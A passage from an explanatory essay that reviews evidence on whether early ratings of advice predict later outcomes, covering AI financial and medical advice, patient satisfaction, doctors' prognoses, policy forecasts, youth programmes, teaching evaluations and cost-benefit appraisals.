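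The advice was worse at handling details and changes in circumstances. It relied heavily on round numbers, such as saving 10% or 20% of income. When simulated people lost their jobs, their spending fell by around half, even if they had plenty of savings. The advice also told people to save more than they should under the theory. To justify that much saving, a person would have to value well-being next year 4.4% more than well-being today, and well-being in thirty years 3.6 times as much. When the request included all the relevant facts, the advice came closer to the theory on spending and saving, but the simulated people still didn't rebalance their investments after markets moved.

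What ordinary users asked also affected their results. When the simulation used only requests from people with low financial literacy, wealth at age 60 was about 4% lower than with requests from people with high literacy. Requests from women led to about 4% less wealth than requests from men, because the model recommended holding less in shares. The researchers also added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to requests that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the gender difference in how much the model recommended putting into risky investments came from what men and women had written, and the other third came from the stated gender alone.

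The method estimates lifetime consequences within months instead of decades, but its accuracy depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation assumes, based on American returns from 1925 to 2006, that shares will earn an average of 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe assets. If shares do much worse than that over the next forty years, advice to put about 65% of savings into them will look less wise. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice exactly every year, and that each year's advice comes from a single exchange that doesn't draw on earlier ones.

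Some of the difference in savings between the simulated and real people could also come from troubles that the simulation leaves out, rather than from the advice. The simulated people face job losses and bad markets, but a real 50-year-old with little saved may also have been through a divorce or a long illness. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether AI advice changes what people do. They also didn't ask respondents to rate the advice, so the study can't show whether users would prefer the answers that left the simulated people better off.

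Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, points out in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) that the models often named specific products users hadn't asked about, such as Vanguard index funds. He considers those recommendations reasonable, but warns that AI companies may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products. A user might not notice if a model started recommending a similar fund that charged half a percentage point more. If the investments returned 5% a year before the extra charge, a lump sum left in that fund for forty years would end up about 17% smaller than it would without the charge.

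## How well ratings of medical advice match later health

Medicine has better records than finance for testing whether immediate ratings predict later outcomes. Health systems routinely survey patients about their care, and death registers record who died and when, so researchers can compare a patient's rating with her health over the next few years. They can also check doctors' predictions for their patients and the profession's consensus on which treatments work.

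### Satisfied patients and the risk of death

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey that asked American adults how often in the past year their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. Respondents also rated all their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one score, divided 51,946 people into four groups by score, and tracked their later outcomes.

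Compared with the least satisfied group, the most satisfied had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay the next year and cost 8.8% more to treat. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied also had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years. These comparisons accounted for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of health care.

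Doctors may be pleasing patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order scans for acute low back pain. But in their own study they did not record which treatments were unnecessary, so they could not test this explanation directly.

The satisfaction ratings are also almost useless for predicting which patients will die. Only 3.8% of the people in the study died. If 3.4% of the least satisfied and 4.3% of the most satisfied had died, the correlation between satisfaction and survival across those two groups would be about −0.02. The two middle groups had almost the same risk as the least satisfied, so the risk didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. A 26% increase in risk would still matter a great deal across a whole country if care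 aimed at satisfying patients caused it.

### Illness and temperament

Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, suggested that the study's methods might explain the result. The most obvious possibility is that very sick people see their doctors often, come to depend on them, rate them highly, and then die of their illness. Fenton and colleagues had checked for this by leaving out people who had three or more chronic diseases and described their health as poor. The extra risk of death for the most satisfied then rose from 26% to 44%.

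The same group later repeated the work with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). Satisfaction was not associated with death within two years when the researchers adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and income. Once they also adjusted for people's own ratings of their health, the most satisfied had 57% higher odds of dying. Adding smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care barely changed this result. Jerant and colleagues argue that if hidden illness explained the link, adjusting for health should have weakened it.

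Temperament could also produce this pattern, because some people are cheerful about everything, including their doctors and their own health. Suppose that half of all patients are cheerful and half are gloomy, and that temperament is unrelated to how sick they are.

| Actual health | Temperament | Rating of doctor | Rating of own health | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Cheerful | High | Excellent | 1% |
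| Healthy | Gloomy | Low | Good | 1% |
| Sick | Cheerful | High | Good | 5% |
| Sick | Gloomy | Low | Poor | 5% |

If the four groups are equally large, 3% of both satisfied and dissatisfied patients die. But among people who call their health "good", the satisfied ones are all sick and the dissatisfied ones are all healthy, so the satisfied ones are five times as likely to die. The doctors in this example don't affect anyone's health. Satisfaction is linked to death only because the researcher adjusted for self-rated health, a second rating by the same person.

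This can't fully explain the link if the other health measures are good. A count of diseases or hospital stays depends less on a patient's mood, and adding those measures did not weaken the link. But the measures are crude and don't, for example, distinguish mild from severe diabetes.

Jerant and colleagues also found the link only in women. They had not predicted this, and they treat it as tentative.

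A study of the same survey gives more reason to doubt that satisfying patients raises their risk of death. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't. Higher ratings were significantly associated with more deaths that care can't prevent, but not with more deaths that it can. If the quality of care explained the link, one would expect the reverse. Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was significantly associated with death on its own. This may be because doctors spend longer with people who are seriously ill.

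Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents moved to a different satisfaction group within a year. One year's score is therefore a poor measure of how satisfied someone was over the whole period.

### What patients can judge

Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*. They found mostly positive links between patients' experience and the safety and effectiveness of their care. The outcomes included patients' own reports of their health and whether they followed treatment, as well as objective measures. A cheerful patient may report both good care and good health, so a link between those two reports is weaker evidence than a link between ratings of care and recorded deaths.

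What patients are asked also matters. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands*, a study of care during the COVID-19 pandemic, points out that "How satisfied were you?" partly measures what the patient expected. Questions about experience cover what happened, such as whether anyone explained which symptoms to watch for at home. A patient can answer that without medical knowledge, and the explanation could plausibly keep her out of hospital. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of the field, cites a study in which higher satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. That study compared hospitals, which largely removes the effect of patients' temperament, because cheerful and gloomy patients tend to average out within each hospital.

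Patient ratings correlate more consistently with deaths and readmissions when the survey asks about a specific visit instead of all care over a long period, according to a journal article summarised in Fierce Healthcare's *3 keys to evaluating patient experience*. Fenton and colleagues used patients' answers about every doctor they had seen in a year, so their result doesn't contradict findings about a single hospital stay.

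Patients seem much less able to judge whether a doctor chose the right treatment. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) compared older patients' ratings with their medical records. The 236 patients rated their care 8 out of 10 on average, but had received only 55% of the care that guidelines recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap*. Patients whose doctors communicated well gave higher ratings, but those who got more of the recommended care did not. A study of 236 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.18, so this one could have missed a weaker correlation. *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China* also reports that patients' views of technical quality correlate only weakly with medical records.

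Chang and colleagues compared patients' ratings with whether their care followed guidelines, which is another early judgment and doesn't measure later health. Their result still shows a limit on what a patient's rating can predict. If she can't tell whether she got the right drug, her rating can reflect the drug's long-term effect only through something else she notices, such as how she feels that week.

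*Patient Satisfaction with Hospital-Based Outpatient Rehabilitation after Stroke in Sweden* (2026) found that men who were satisfied with parts of their rehabilitation tended to be more satisfied with life at discharge, but that the association was weaker a year later.

Researchers disagree about how to use the surveys. In *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth*, Anhang Price and Elliott (2014) defend well-designed surveys as fair indicators that complement other measures of quality. Jerant and colleagues want health systems to reduce the rewards and penalties tied to satisfaction, because a good doctor sometimes has to refuse a request or raise an unwelcome subject, such as opioid addiction. They would still use the scores to find doctors with consistently poor ratings, who may communicate badly or be burnt out. The evidence supports this use better than a bonus for every extra point,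 because patients judge communication well but treatment poorly.

### How long patients have left

Doctors know more than patients, and a doctor who refers someone to a hospice soon learns how long that person lived. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors to predict how long 468 patients would live when they were referred. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the median prediction was 77 days and the median survival was 24 days.

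Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 33% of the patient's actual survival time. Only 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too long, and 17% were too short. On average, doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, which is larger than the ratio of the two medians because a few enormous overestimates can raise the average a lot. For example, if a doctor predicts sixty days and the patient dies after two, the prediction is thirty times too long.

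The 20% sounds worse than it is. Suppose a patient has the same chance of dying each day, and the doctor knows exactly what that chance is. Her best middle estimate is the median, m. It will be within 33% of the actual survival time only if the patient lives between about 0.75m and 1.5m, which has a probability of

2^(−0.75) − 2^(−1.5) ≈ 0.24.

So even this doctor would be "accurate" for only 24% of patients. But her errors would be fairly balanced, with 41% of predictions too long and 35% too short. The real doctors' predictions were too long nearly four times as often as too short, which shows a strong bias towards optimism in addition to the unavoidable uncertainty.

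The bias can affect advice because a doctor who expects a patient to live for months may recommend a harsh treatment or wait too long to suggest hospice care. Doctors who had known their patients longer made less accurate predictions.

In White and colleagues' review, most groups of doctors predicted a longer median survival than their patients had, but a few predicted a shorter one. The predicted medians ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long.

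Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) in effect asked cancer specialists to consider 100 patients like the one in front of them and estimate how long the worst-off 10%, the middle patient and the best-off 10% would live. These estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the 102 actual patients died sooner than their doctor had predicted for the worst-off 10%. Giving a range also lets a doctor be honest about uncertainty in a way that giving a single number of days doesn't.

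Doctors also do better with broad categories. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival in the Prognosis in Palliative care Study II*, doctors and nurses jointly predicted whether each of 1,833 people with incurable cancer would live for days, weeks or months. They were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 77% of cases, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that happened within a week.

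Another common method is for doctors to ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died in the next 12 months. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, a review of care for the dying, reports that about 37% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised the doctor died within that time. The review treats this as a failure of prediction, but the wording of the question may be partly responsible, because a doctor could reasonably be unsurprised by an event with a 37% chance of happening.

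The review also found no consistent evidence that experience improves accuracy, or that predictions of imminent death are better than predictions for a year ahead. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition would suggest that both are true, since death gives doctors unmistakable feedback and usually comes quickly in a hospice. One possible reason is that doctors rarely write down a prediction and compare it with the result.

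### Which treatments will work

Medical advice requires both a prognosis, which is a forecast about the patient, and a judgment about what a treatment will change. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to estimate the chance that each of five trials in their own field would succeed.

The specialists' forecasts of success averaged 34%, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded, but the specialists could hardly tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful trial and one unsuccessful one, a specialist would have given the successful trial the higher probability about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Averaging their forecasts improved the score to 0.25, but the averaged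 forecasts did not distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones either.

The study covered only a small set of trials, and trials are an unusually hard test of judgment because researchers usually run them when experts are unsure whether a treatment works. They don't run trials to find out whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes, for example. Specialists could therefore do well on most of the advice they give and still do badly on the questions that reach a trial. But advice to try a promising new drug depends on the kind of judgment that Benjamin and colleagues tested.

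### Practices that trials contradicted

Sometimes the whole profession recommends a treatment before anyone has tested it properly. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for trials that found an established practice no better than doing less or using an older alternative. Of the 3,017 randomised trials they started with, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,229 tested established ones with positive or inconclusive results. The other 415 were apparent reversals. The researchers removed 19 of these because systematic reviews contradicted them, leaving 396.

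In the 1990s, studies without random assignment linked bypass surgery on a beating heart to better early results than the usual method, in which surgeons stop the heart and use a pump. Two trials found no long-term benefit. In one, of 2,203 patients, those who had surgery without the pump were 28% more likely to die within five years. The other, of 4,752 patients, found almost no difference between the two methods after about five years.

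The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials, but about 24% of those that tested established practices. Neither figure is the share of medical advice that is wrong. Researchers tend to test practices they doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers test half of those but only a tenth of the 900 that do. They will test 140 practices and find that 50 (36%) don't work, even though the true share is 10%. The bias could also run the other way, because some useless practices may seem so obviously right that nobody tests them.

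The share of reversals also depends on which journals are reviewed. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites an earlier review of one leading journal, in which 40% of the articles that re-examined an established practice found evidence for a reversal. The corresponding share in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* was 13% (64 of 495 trials).

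The reversals are also not all equally certain. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of them and were inconclusive on 28%, and the rest had no systematic review. One reversal comes from a trial of yearly breast screening for women in their forties, in which the women offered screening had a 17% lower death rate from breast cancer. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the trial did not show that screening has no effect. Some practices also appear on the list more than once, since it includes both of the bypass trials.

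The list shows that professional agreement doesn't prove a treatment works. Hormone therapy after menopause was one of the most commonly prescribed medicines of the 1990s. After a large set of trials found a complicated mix of risks and benefits, the researchers advised against using it to prevent chronic disease.

### Drugs that passed the early test

Doctors can be badly wrong about a treatment even when an objective sign suggests it is working. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, and they accepted a steadier heartbeat as the sign of success.

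The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives:

1. Doctors gave patients the drugs openly, to find one that suppressed each person's extra beats.
2. Patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed went on to the main trial.
3. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to take the drug or an identical-looking placebo.
4. They then counted the deaths in each group.

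Every patient in the main trial had therefore already passed the early test. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for encainide and flecainide in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped it early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

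The extra beats did predict death, but largely because heart damage caused both. Suppressing the beats did not repair the damage, and the drugs could set off a fatal rhythm. A measurement used in place of a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. Correlation with the outcome across patients is not enough to make a surrogate trustworthy, because a treatment can improve the measurement while making the outcome worse.

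Doctors would not have noticed the mistake from ordinary experience. A doctor who treated twenty such patients for ten months would expect about 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without them. One extra death among people with serious heart disease would not have looked suspicious, and each patient's chart would have shown that the drug was doing what she wanted. She would have had good reason to rate her own advice highly.

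The case of the cancer drug bevacizumab was similar but less dramatic. American regulators approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after it delayed tumour growth. Later studies found that it did not help patients live longer, and the regulators withdrew the approval in 2011. Herrera-Perez and colleagues put its cost at $88,000 per patient per year.

### Whether people can recognise accurate AI advice

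Many people now ask AI models about their symptoms. Doctors can often check the answers to medical questions, unlike the answers to many of the personal problems people bring to these models. Researchers can therefore test, without waiting years for the outcome, whether users recognise accurate medical advice.

Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors on a health website and others from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice, including some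 that was potentially harmful.

The participants only read the answers, though, and couldn't ask questions or look anything up. Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

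| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used an AI model did no better than those who used their normal sources. Some left out important details when they described the problem. Others got a mix of good and bad suggestions and didn't pick out the good ones. Their ratings would be a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because they had trouble telling which suggestions to follow.

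Both experiments used doctors' opinions as the standard of accuracy, so neither shows what would have happened to anyone's health. The models tested are also well behind current ones. A newer model might ask for missing details and make fewer bad suggestions, which would get people better advice even if they were no better at judging it. Higher scores on medical exams alone would not solve the problem, because GPT-4o and the other models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when given the full description.

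## Whether evaluators can tell which policies will work

Governments and charities sometimes test a policy by choosing at random which people or villages get it. If experts forecast the policy's effect beforehand, researchers can compare the forecasts with the measured effect. These forecasts are unusually relevant to advice because they predict the difference an action makes. Comparing them with the results also provides some of the best evidence that people can judge a proposal before seeing its results, at least over a few years.

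### Forecasts of trial results

The largest collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and ask people to predict what it will find. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. They had 53,298 forecasts, and results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters generally expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the real effect.

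How much the optimism matters depends on the decision. If forecasters double the size of every effect, their forecasts still have a correlation of 1 with the real effects, and an official who uses them to choose between two programmes will always choose the better one. But an official using the same forecasts to decide whether to run a single programme could approve one that costs £100 a person because the forecast benefit is £150, when the real benefit is £75.

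Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's own field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. According to a post that DellaVigna (2025) shared, this was because a subset of people were persistently overconfident. Others were consistently accurate across studies, so past accuracy would be a better basis than confidence for deciding whose judgment to trust.

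An earlier experiment suggests how strongly forecasts can correlate with results in good conditions. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The correlation between the average forecast and the actual result was 0.77. If forecasts and results were normally distributed, a correlation this high would mean that the average forecast was higher for the more effective of two incentives about 78% of the time. However, the incentives differed in little more than a paragraph of instructions, and the researchers measured the workers' effort within minutes.

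Individual experts did much worse than the average forecast, which was more accurate than 96% of forecasters. This matters because advice often gets only one reviewer. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The trials covered policies such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training, and outcomes such as employment and household consumption. Individual experts identified the better of two policies 65% of the time, which corresponds to a validity of about 0.45, assuming normality as before. That is well above chance and far better than the 52% that cancer specialists achieved with drug trials.

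Ordinary people are worse than experts at predicting which policies will work. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education policy experiment. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and the policy's effects. A government that relied on public ratings of a proposal would therefore lose much of the information that experts could provide.

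*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that professional behavioural scientists predicted the effects of policies no better, and often worse, than simple rules such as assuming that any policy will have no effect. Even the most experienced scientists overestimated the effect of *nudges*, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They were less biased than novices, but their remaining bias was larger than the difference between the two groups. One possible reason is that behavioural scientists may not face the kind of pressure found in markets, which tend to push out traders who make bad decisions.

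Experts' forecasts can be less accurate than the "no effect" rule and still be useful. Suppose two policies raise school attendance by 1 and 3 percentage points, and an expert predicts 5 and 9. Her mean squared error is 26, against 5 for someone who predicts zero for both. But she has ranked the policies correctly, which the rule can't do. Shrinking her forecasts towards zero would keep the ranking and remove much of the error. The Social Science Prediction Platform's newsletter recommends this kind of adjustment, along with averaging even a small group of forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

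No scored forecast on the platform could have looked more than about five years ahead, because the first projects were posted in 2020 and DellaVigna and Vivalt published their analysis in 2025. The results are therefore strong evidence for present judgment over short horizons, but much weaker evidence about advice whose benefits take decades to appear.

### Why effects can be harder to predict than events

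Most research on forecasting concerns states of the world, such as whether unemployment will be 5% next year, rather than effects, such as whether a training scheme will cut unemployment by one point compared with having no scheme. The economist David Bernard points this out in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding request on the research crowdfunding site Manifund. The 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders also concern states.

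People can predict an outcome's level well and still be wrong about how a change will affect it. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn and colleagues handed in "lost" wallets at places such as hotels and banks, and counted how often the staff contacted the owner. They randomly varied the amount of money in the wallets. Economists predicted the results as follows.

| Money in the wallet | None | $13 | $94 |
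|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate that economists predicted | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for wallets that held $94 exactly, but they expected the money to lower the rate by 3 points, and it raised it by 27. Someone who checked only their forecast for the $94 wallets would have wrongly concluded that they understood honesty very well.

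Many quantities, such as world population, are easy to predict because they change slowly. The effect of a new policy is harder to predict because the policy has no history to extrapolate from and its effect is usually small compared with existing differences between people or places.

A short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a forecaster predicts employment with and without a training scheme, that her two errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between them is c. The error in her forecast of the effect then has a standard deviation of

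σ√(2(1 − c)).

If σ is 5 percentage points and c is 0.5, this comes to 5 points. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing towns whose employment rates range from 40% to 80%, but it would make a scheme that raises employment by one point very hard to distinguish from one that raises it by four.

If c is 0.9, the same formula gives an error of only 2.2 points, because most of the forecaster's mistakes apply equally to people with and without the scheme and cancel out. An unexpected recession, for instance, ruins a forecast of unemployment but may hardly change the effect of a training scheme. This may partly explain why social scientists have done reasonably well on the platform but badly at forecasting social trends. In two tournaments described by UCLA Anderson Review, academics made monthly forecasts of such trends for a year and were, on average, no more accurate than members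 of the public or simple statistical rules.

Over longer periods, less of the error cancels out. A village that missed out on a school-building programme may get a school from another donor five years later, which would shrink the programme's effect even if the schools it built are doing well. To predict the effect after a decade, a forecaster has to predict what will happen in villages both with and without the programme.

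### Effects after five years or more

In *community-driven development*, donors give villages money and let them decide how to spend it. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues returned to a randomised programme of this kind in Sierra Leone 11 years after it started, in *Long Run Effects of Aid*. They found large, lasting gains in local public goods and market activity, and modest improvements in local institutions. They compared these results with forecasts by government and university experts from Sierra Leone and abroad. Local policymakers were too optimistic, despite knowing the country well.

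Vivalt's *Forecasting Research Results* reports that policymakers expected more of programmes than researchers did, and disagreed more with one another. By contrast, Bernard, Lee and Wang's *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023) examined nine trials and found that statistical estimates of long-run effects from early results tended to be too low.

Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger tested forecasts of long-run effects more systematically in *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024). To avoid a long wait, they used seven trials that had begun years earlier. Only early results had been published, typically from two years after the start of the trial, and results from five to ten years after the start were about to become available. Predicting a trial's ten-year results from its two-year results was roughly like making an eight-year forecast.

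The researchers collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people. These were academics, members of the public, and a small number of experienced forecasters with good records on forecasting websites. Bernard had hoped to recruit 30 of the experienced forecasters at $50 an hour, but many thought the pay was too low or were too busy.

Both the academics and the experienced forecasters did better than the public on every measure. The two groups' central estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the forecasters did better on a log score, which also accounts for the range of effects each person thought possible.

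These measures can differ. Suppose two people both expect a programme to raise incomes by 5%, and the true effect is zero. One gives her forecast a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the other gives his 6. Their central estimates are equally wrong, but their log scores are −13.4 and −3.1 (higher is better). The experienced forecasters' advantage came at least partly from being more realistic about what they didn't know, though all three groups were overconfident.

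Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy. Randomly chosen participants also received advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place where it ran, but there was no evidence that any of these helped. An official who reads a longer briefing may therefore feel better informed but rate the proposal no more accurately.

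Seven trials can't provide a reliable estimate of how quickly accuracy falls with time, because they tested different programmes over different periods. A trial with ten-year results might be harder to predict because of its length or because of what it tested. If anything, the test was easier than giving advice about the next ten years, because the participants already knew about wars, recessions and other events since the trials began, which a real adviser would have had to predict.

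### A programme that participants said had helped

Programmes collect ratings from the people they serve as well as from experts. Participants know things that experts don't, such as whether a counsellor kept her promises, but the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study shows how misleading their ratings can be.

The physician Richard Cabot founded the study in Massachusetts in the 1930s to find out whether friendly guidance could keep boys out of crime. Staff matched boys in pairs by age, family background and how likely they seemed to become delinquent, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the boys chosen for help about twice a month, for about five years on average. They arranged tutoring, medical care and places at summer camps, and put boys in touch with groups such as the Scouts. The other boys provided information about themselves but received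 nothing from the programme. The programme ended in 1945 with 253 pairs.

Thirty years later, the criminologist Joan McCord set out to trace all 506 men. In *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (1978), she reported that about two-thirds of the men who had been in the programme and answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them. Some said it had kept them off the streets, and others said it had taught them to trust people.

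McCord also searched the records of courts, hospitals and other institutions. Roughly equal numbers of men in each group had broken the law, so the programme had failed at its main purpose. Among these offenders, 78% of the men from the programme had committed at least one more crime, compared with 67% of the others. The men from the programme also showed more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, reported more stress-related illnesses, had less prestigious jobs and were less satisfied with their work. Similar numbers had died in each group, but the men from the programme had died younger.

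These men gave their ratings after thirty years, but each knew only how his own life had gone. A man who had been to prison once could sincerely believe that he would have gone three times without his counsellor. He had no way to find out what had happened to the boy the coin toss had left without a counsellor, so waiting longer would not have made his rating more accurate.

McCord considered several ways the programme's kindness could have harmed the boys, including by making them depend on outside help or by raising expectations that their later lives did not meet. In *When Interventions Harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin found that the damage was concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, which suggests that boys at the camps encouraged one another to misbehave. Boys who enjoyed the camps would have had little reason to suspect this harm.

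The evidence that the programme did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in mortality between the groups 72 years after the programme.

The study also doesn't give the validity of the men's ratings. It shows that most were favourable while the programme's average effect was zero or worse. Men who praised the programme might still have gained more from it, or lost less, than men who didn't. If so, the ratings could have helped staff decide which boys to keep visiting, even though they were useless for deciding whether to run the programme.

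### Students' ratings of their teachers

Universities provide a better test of whether ratings can distinguish between advisers, because many students rate each teacher and then take harder courses. But students usually choose their teachers, and if ambitious students seek out a demanding professor, they will do well later whatever she teaches them.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Students in every section of a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. They must then take a set of more advanced courses, so weaker students can't drop the subject before gaps in their learning show up.

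Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings, but their students tended to do worse in later courses. Less experienced professors without doctorates were better at raising marks in the first course but worse than more experienced ones at preparing students for later courses. Carrell and West think students reward teachers for high marks and punish them for the harder work that leads to deeper learning. The exam at the end of the first course was also a misleading early sign, although it was an objective test that every student took.

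In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar result at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to classes at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got lower ratings. The ratings also varied with the weather on the day students filled in the forms, which suggests that they partly measured students' mood at the time.

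When higher ratings predict worse outcomes, a university that hires the best-rated teachers does worse than one that chooses at random. However, Braga and colleagues found that this negative relationship was weaker in classes with more high-ability students. They explain that good teaching demands effort from students, which weaker students find more unpleasant. How well ratings predict outcomes depends greatly on who gives them, as with policy forecasts.

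Teaching resembles long-term advice in some ways. A professor who sets difficult homework and a financial adviser who tells a client to save more both ask for effort or sacrifice now, and the benefit comes after the student or client has rated them. Either could get a higher rating by asking for less.

Teaching differs from advising in ways that limit the comparison. Students rate a teacher after months of lessons, while a client may rate an adviser after an hour. Teachers can please students with easy marks, but advisers have to use other means, such as optimistic assumptions about investment returns. Teaching also works by changing what a student can do, whereas a client can benefit from a sound pension plan without understanding it. She might therefore be right to rate an undemanding plan highly, such as one that only moves her savings to a cheaper fund. The results from the two universities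 are most relevant to advice that works only if the client makes an unpleasant effort.

The later courses also came within a few years, and grades in them are only a step towards a career. The studies show that the relationship can reverse between one term and the next, but not what it would be after thirty years.

### Official appraisals of public projects

Governments also rate projects before approving them. A *cost-benefit analysis* adds up a project's expected benefits in money and divides them by its expected costs. A ratio above 1 means the project is expected to be worth more than it costs. Unlike a student's rating, the analysis is a detailed professional judgment with predictions that others can check.

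In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared such estimates with the outcomes of 2,062 public investment projects of eight types. On average, the projects cost more and produced smaller benefits than estimated. The first two columns of the table give the average cost and benefit errors for three of the types. The last column shows what a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 would become if both errors were average for the project's type.

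| Type of project | Actual cost compared with estimate | Actual benefit compared with estimate | Real ratio when the forecast is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 24% higher | 4% lower | 1.16 |
| Rail | 40% higher | 34% lower | 0.71 |
| Dams | 96% higher | 11% lower | 0.68 |

A typical road would still be worth building, while a typical railway or dam with equally favorable forecasts would lose money for society. The calculation is rough because Flyvbjerg and Bester had figures on benefits for fewer projects than they had for costs. Some of the extra spending may also have paid for things governments added later, such as more stations, and so reflect changes of plan as well as forecasting errors. A railway that attracts few passengers in its first years may also attract more later.

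Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that such large, one-sided errors make cost-benefit analysis, as governments now use it, a poor guide to spending. They attribute the errors mainly to human behaviour, including planners' optimism.

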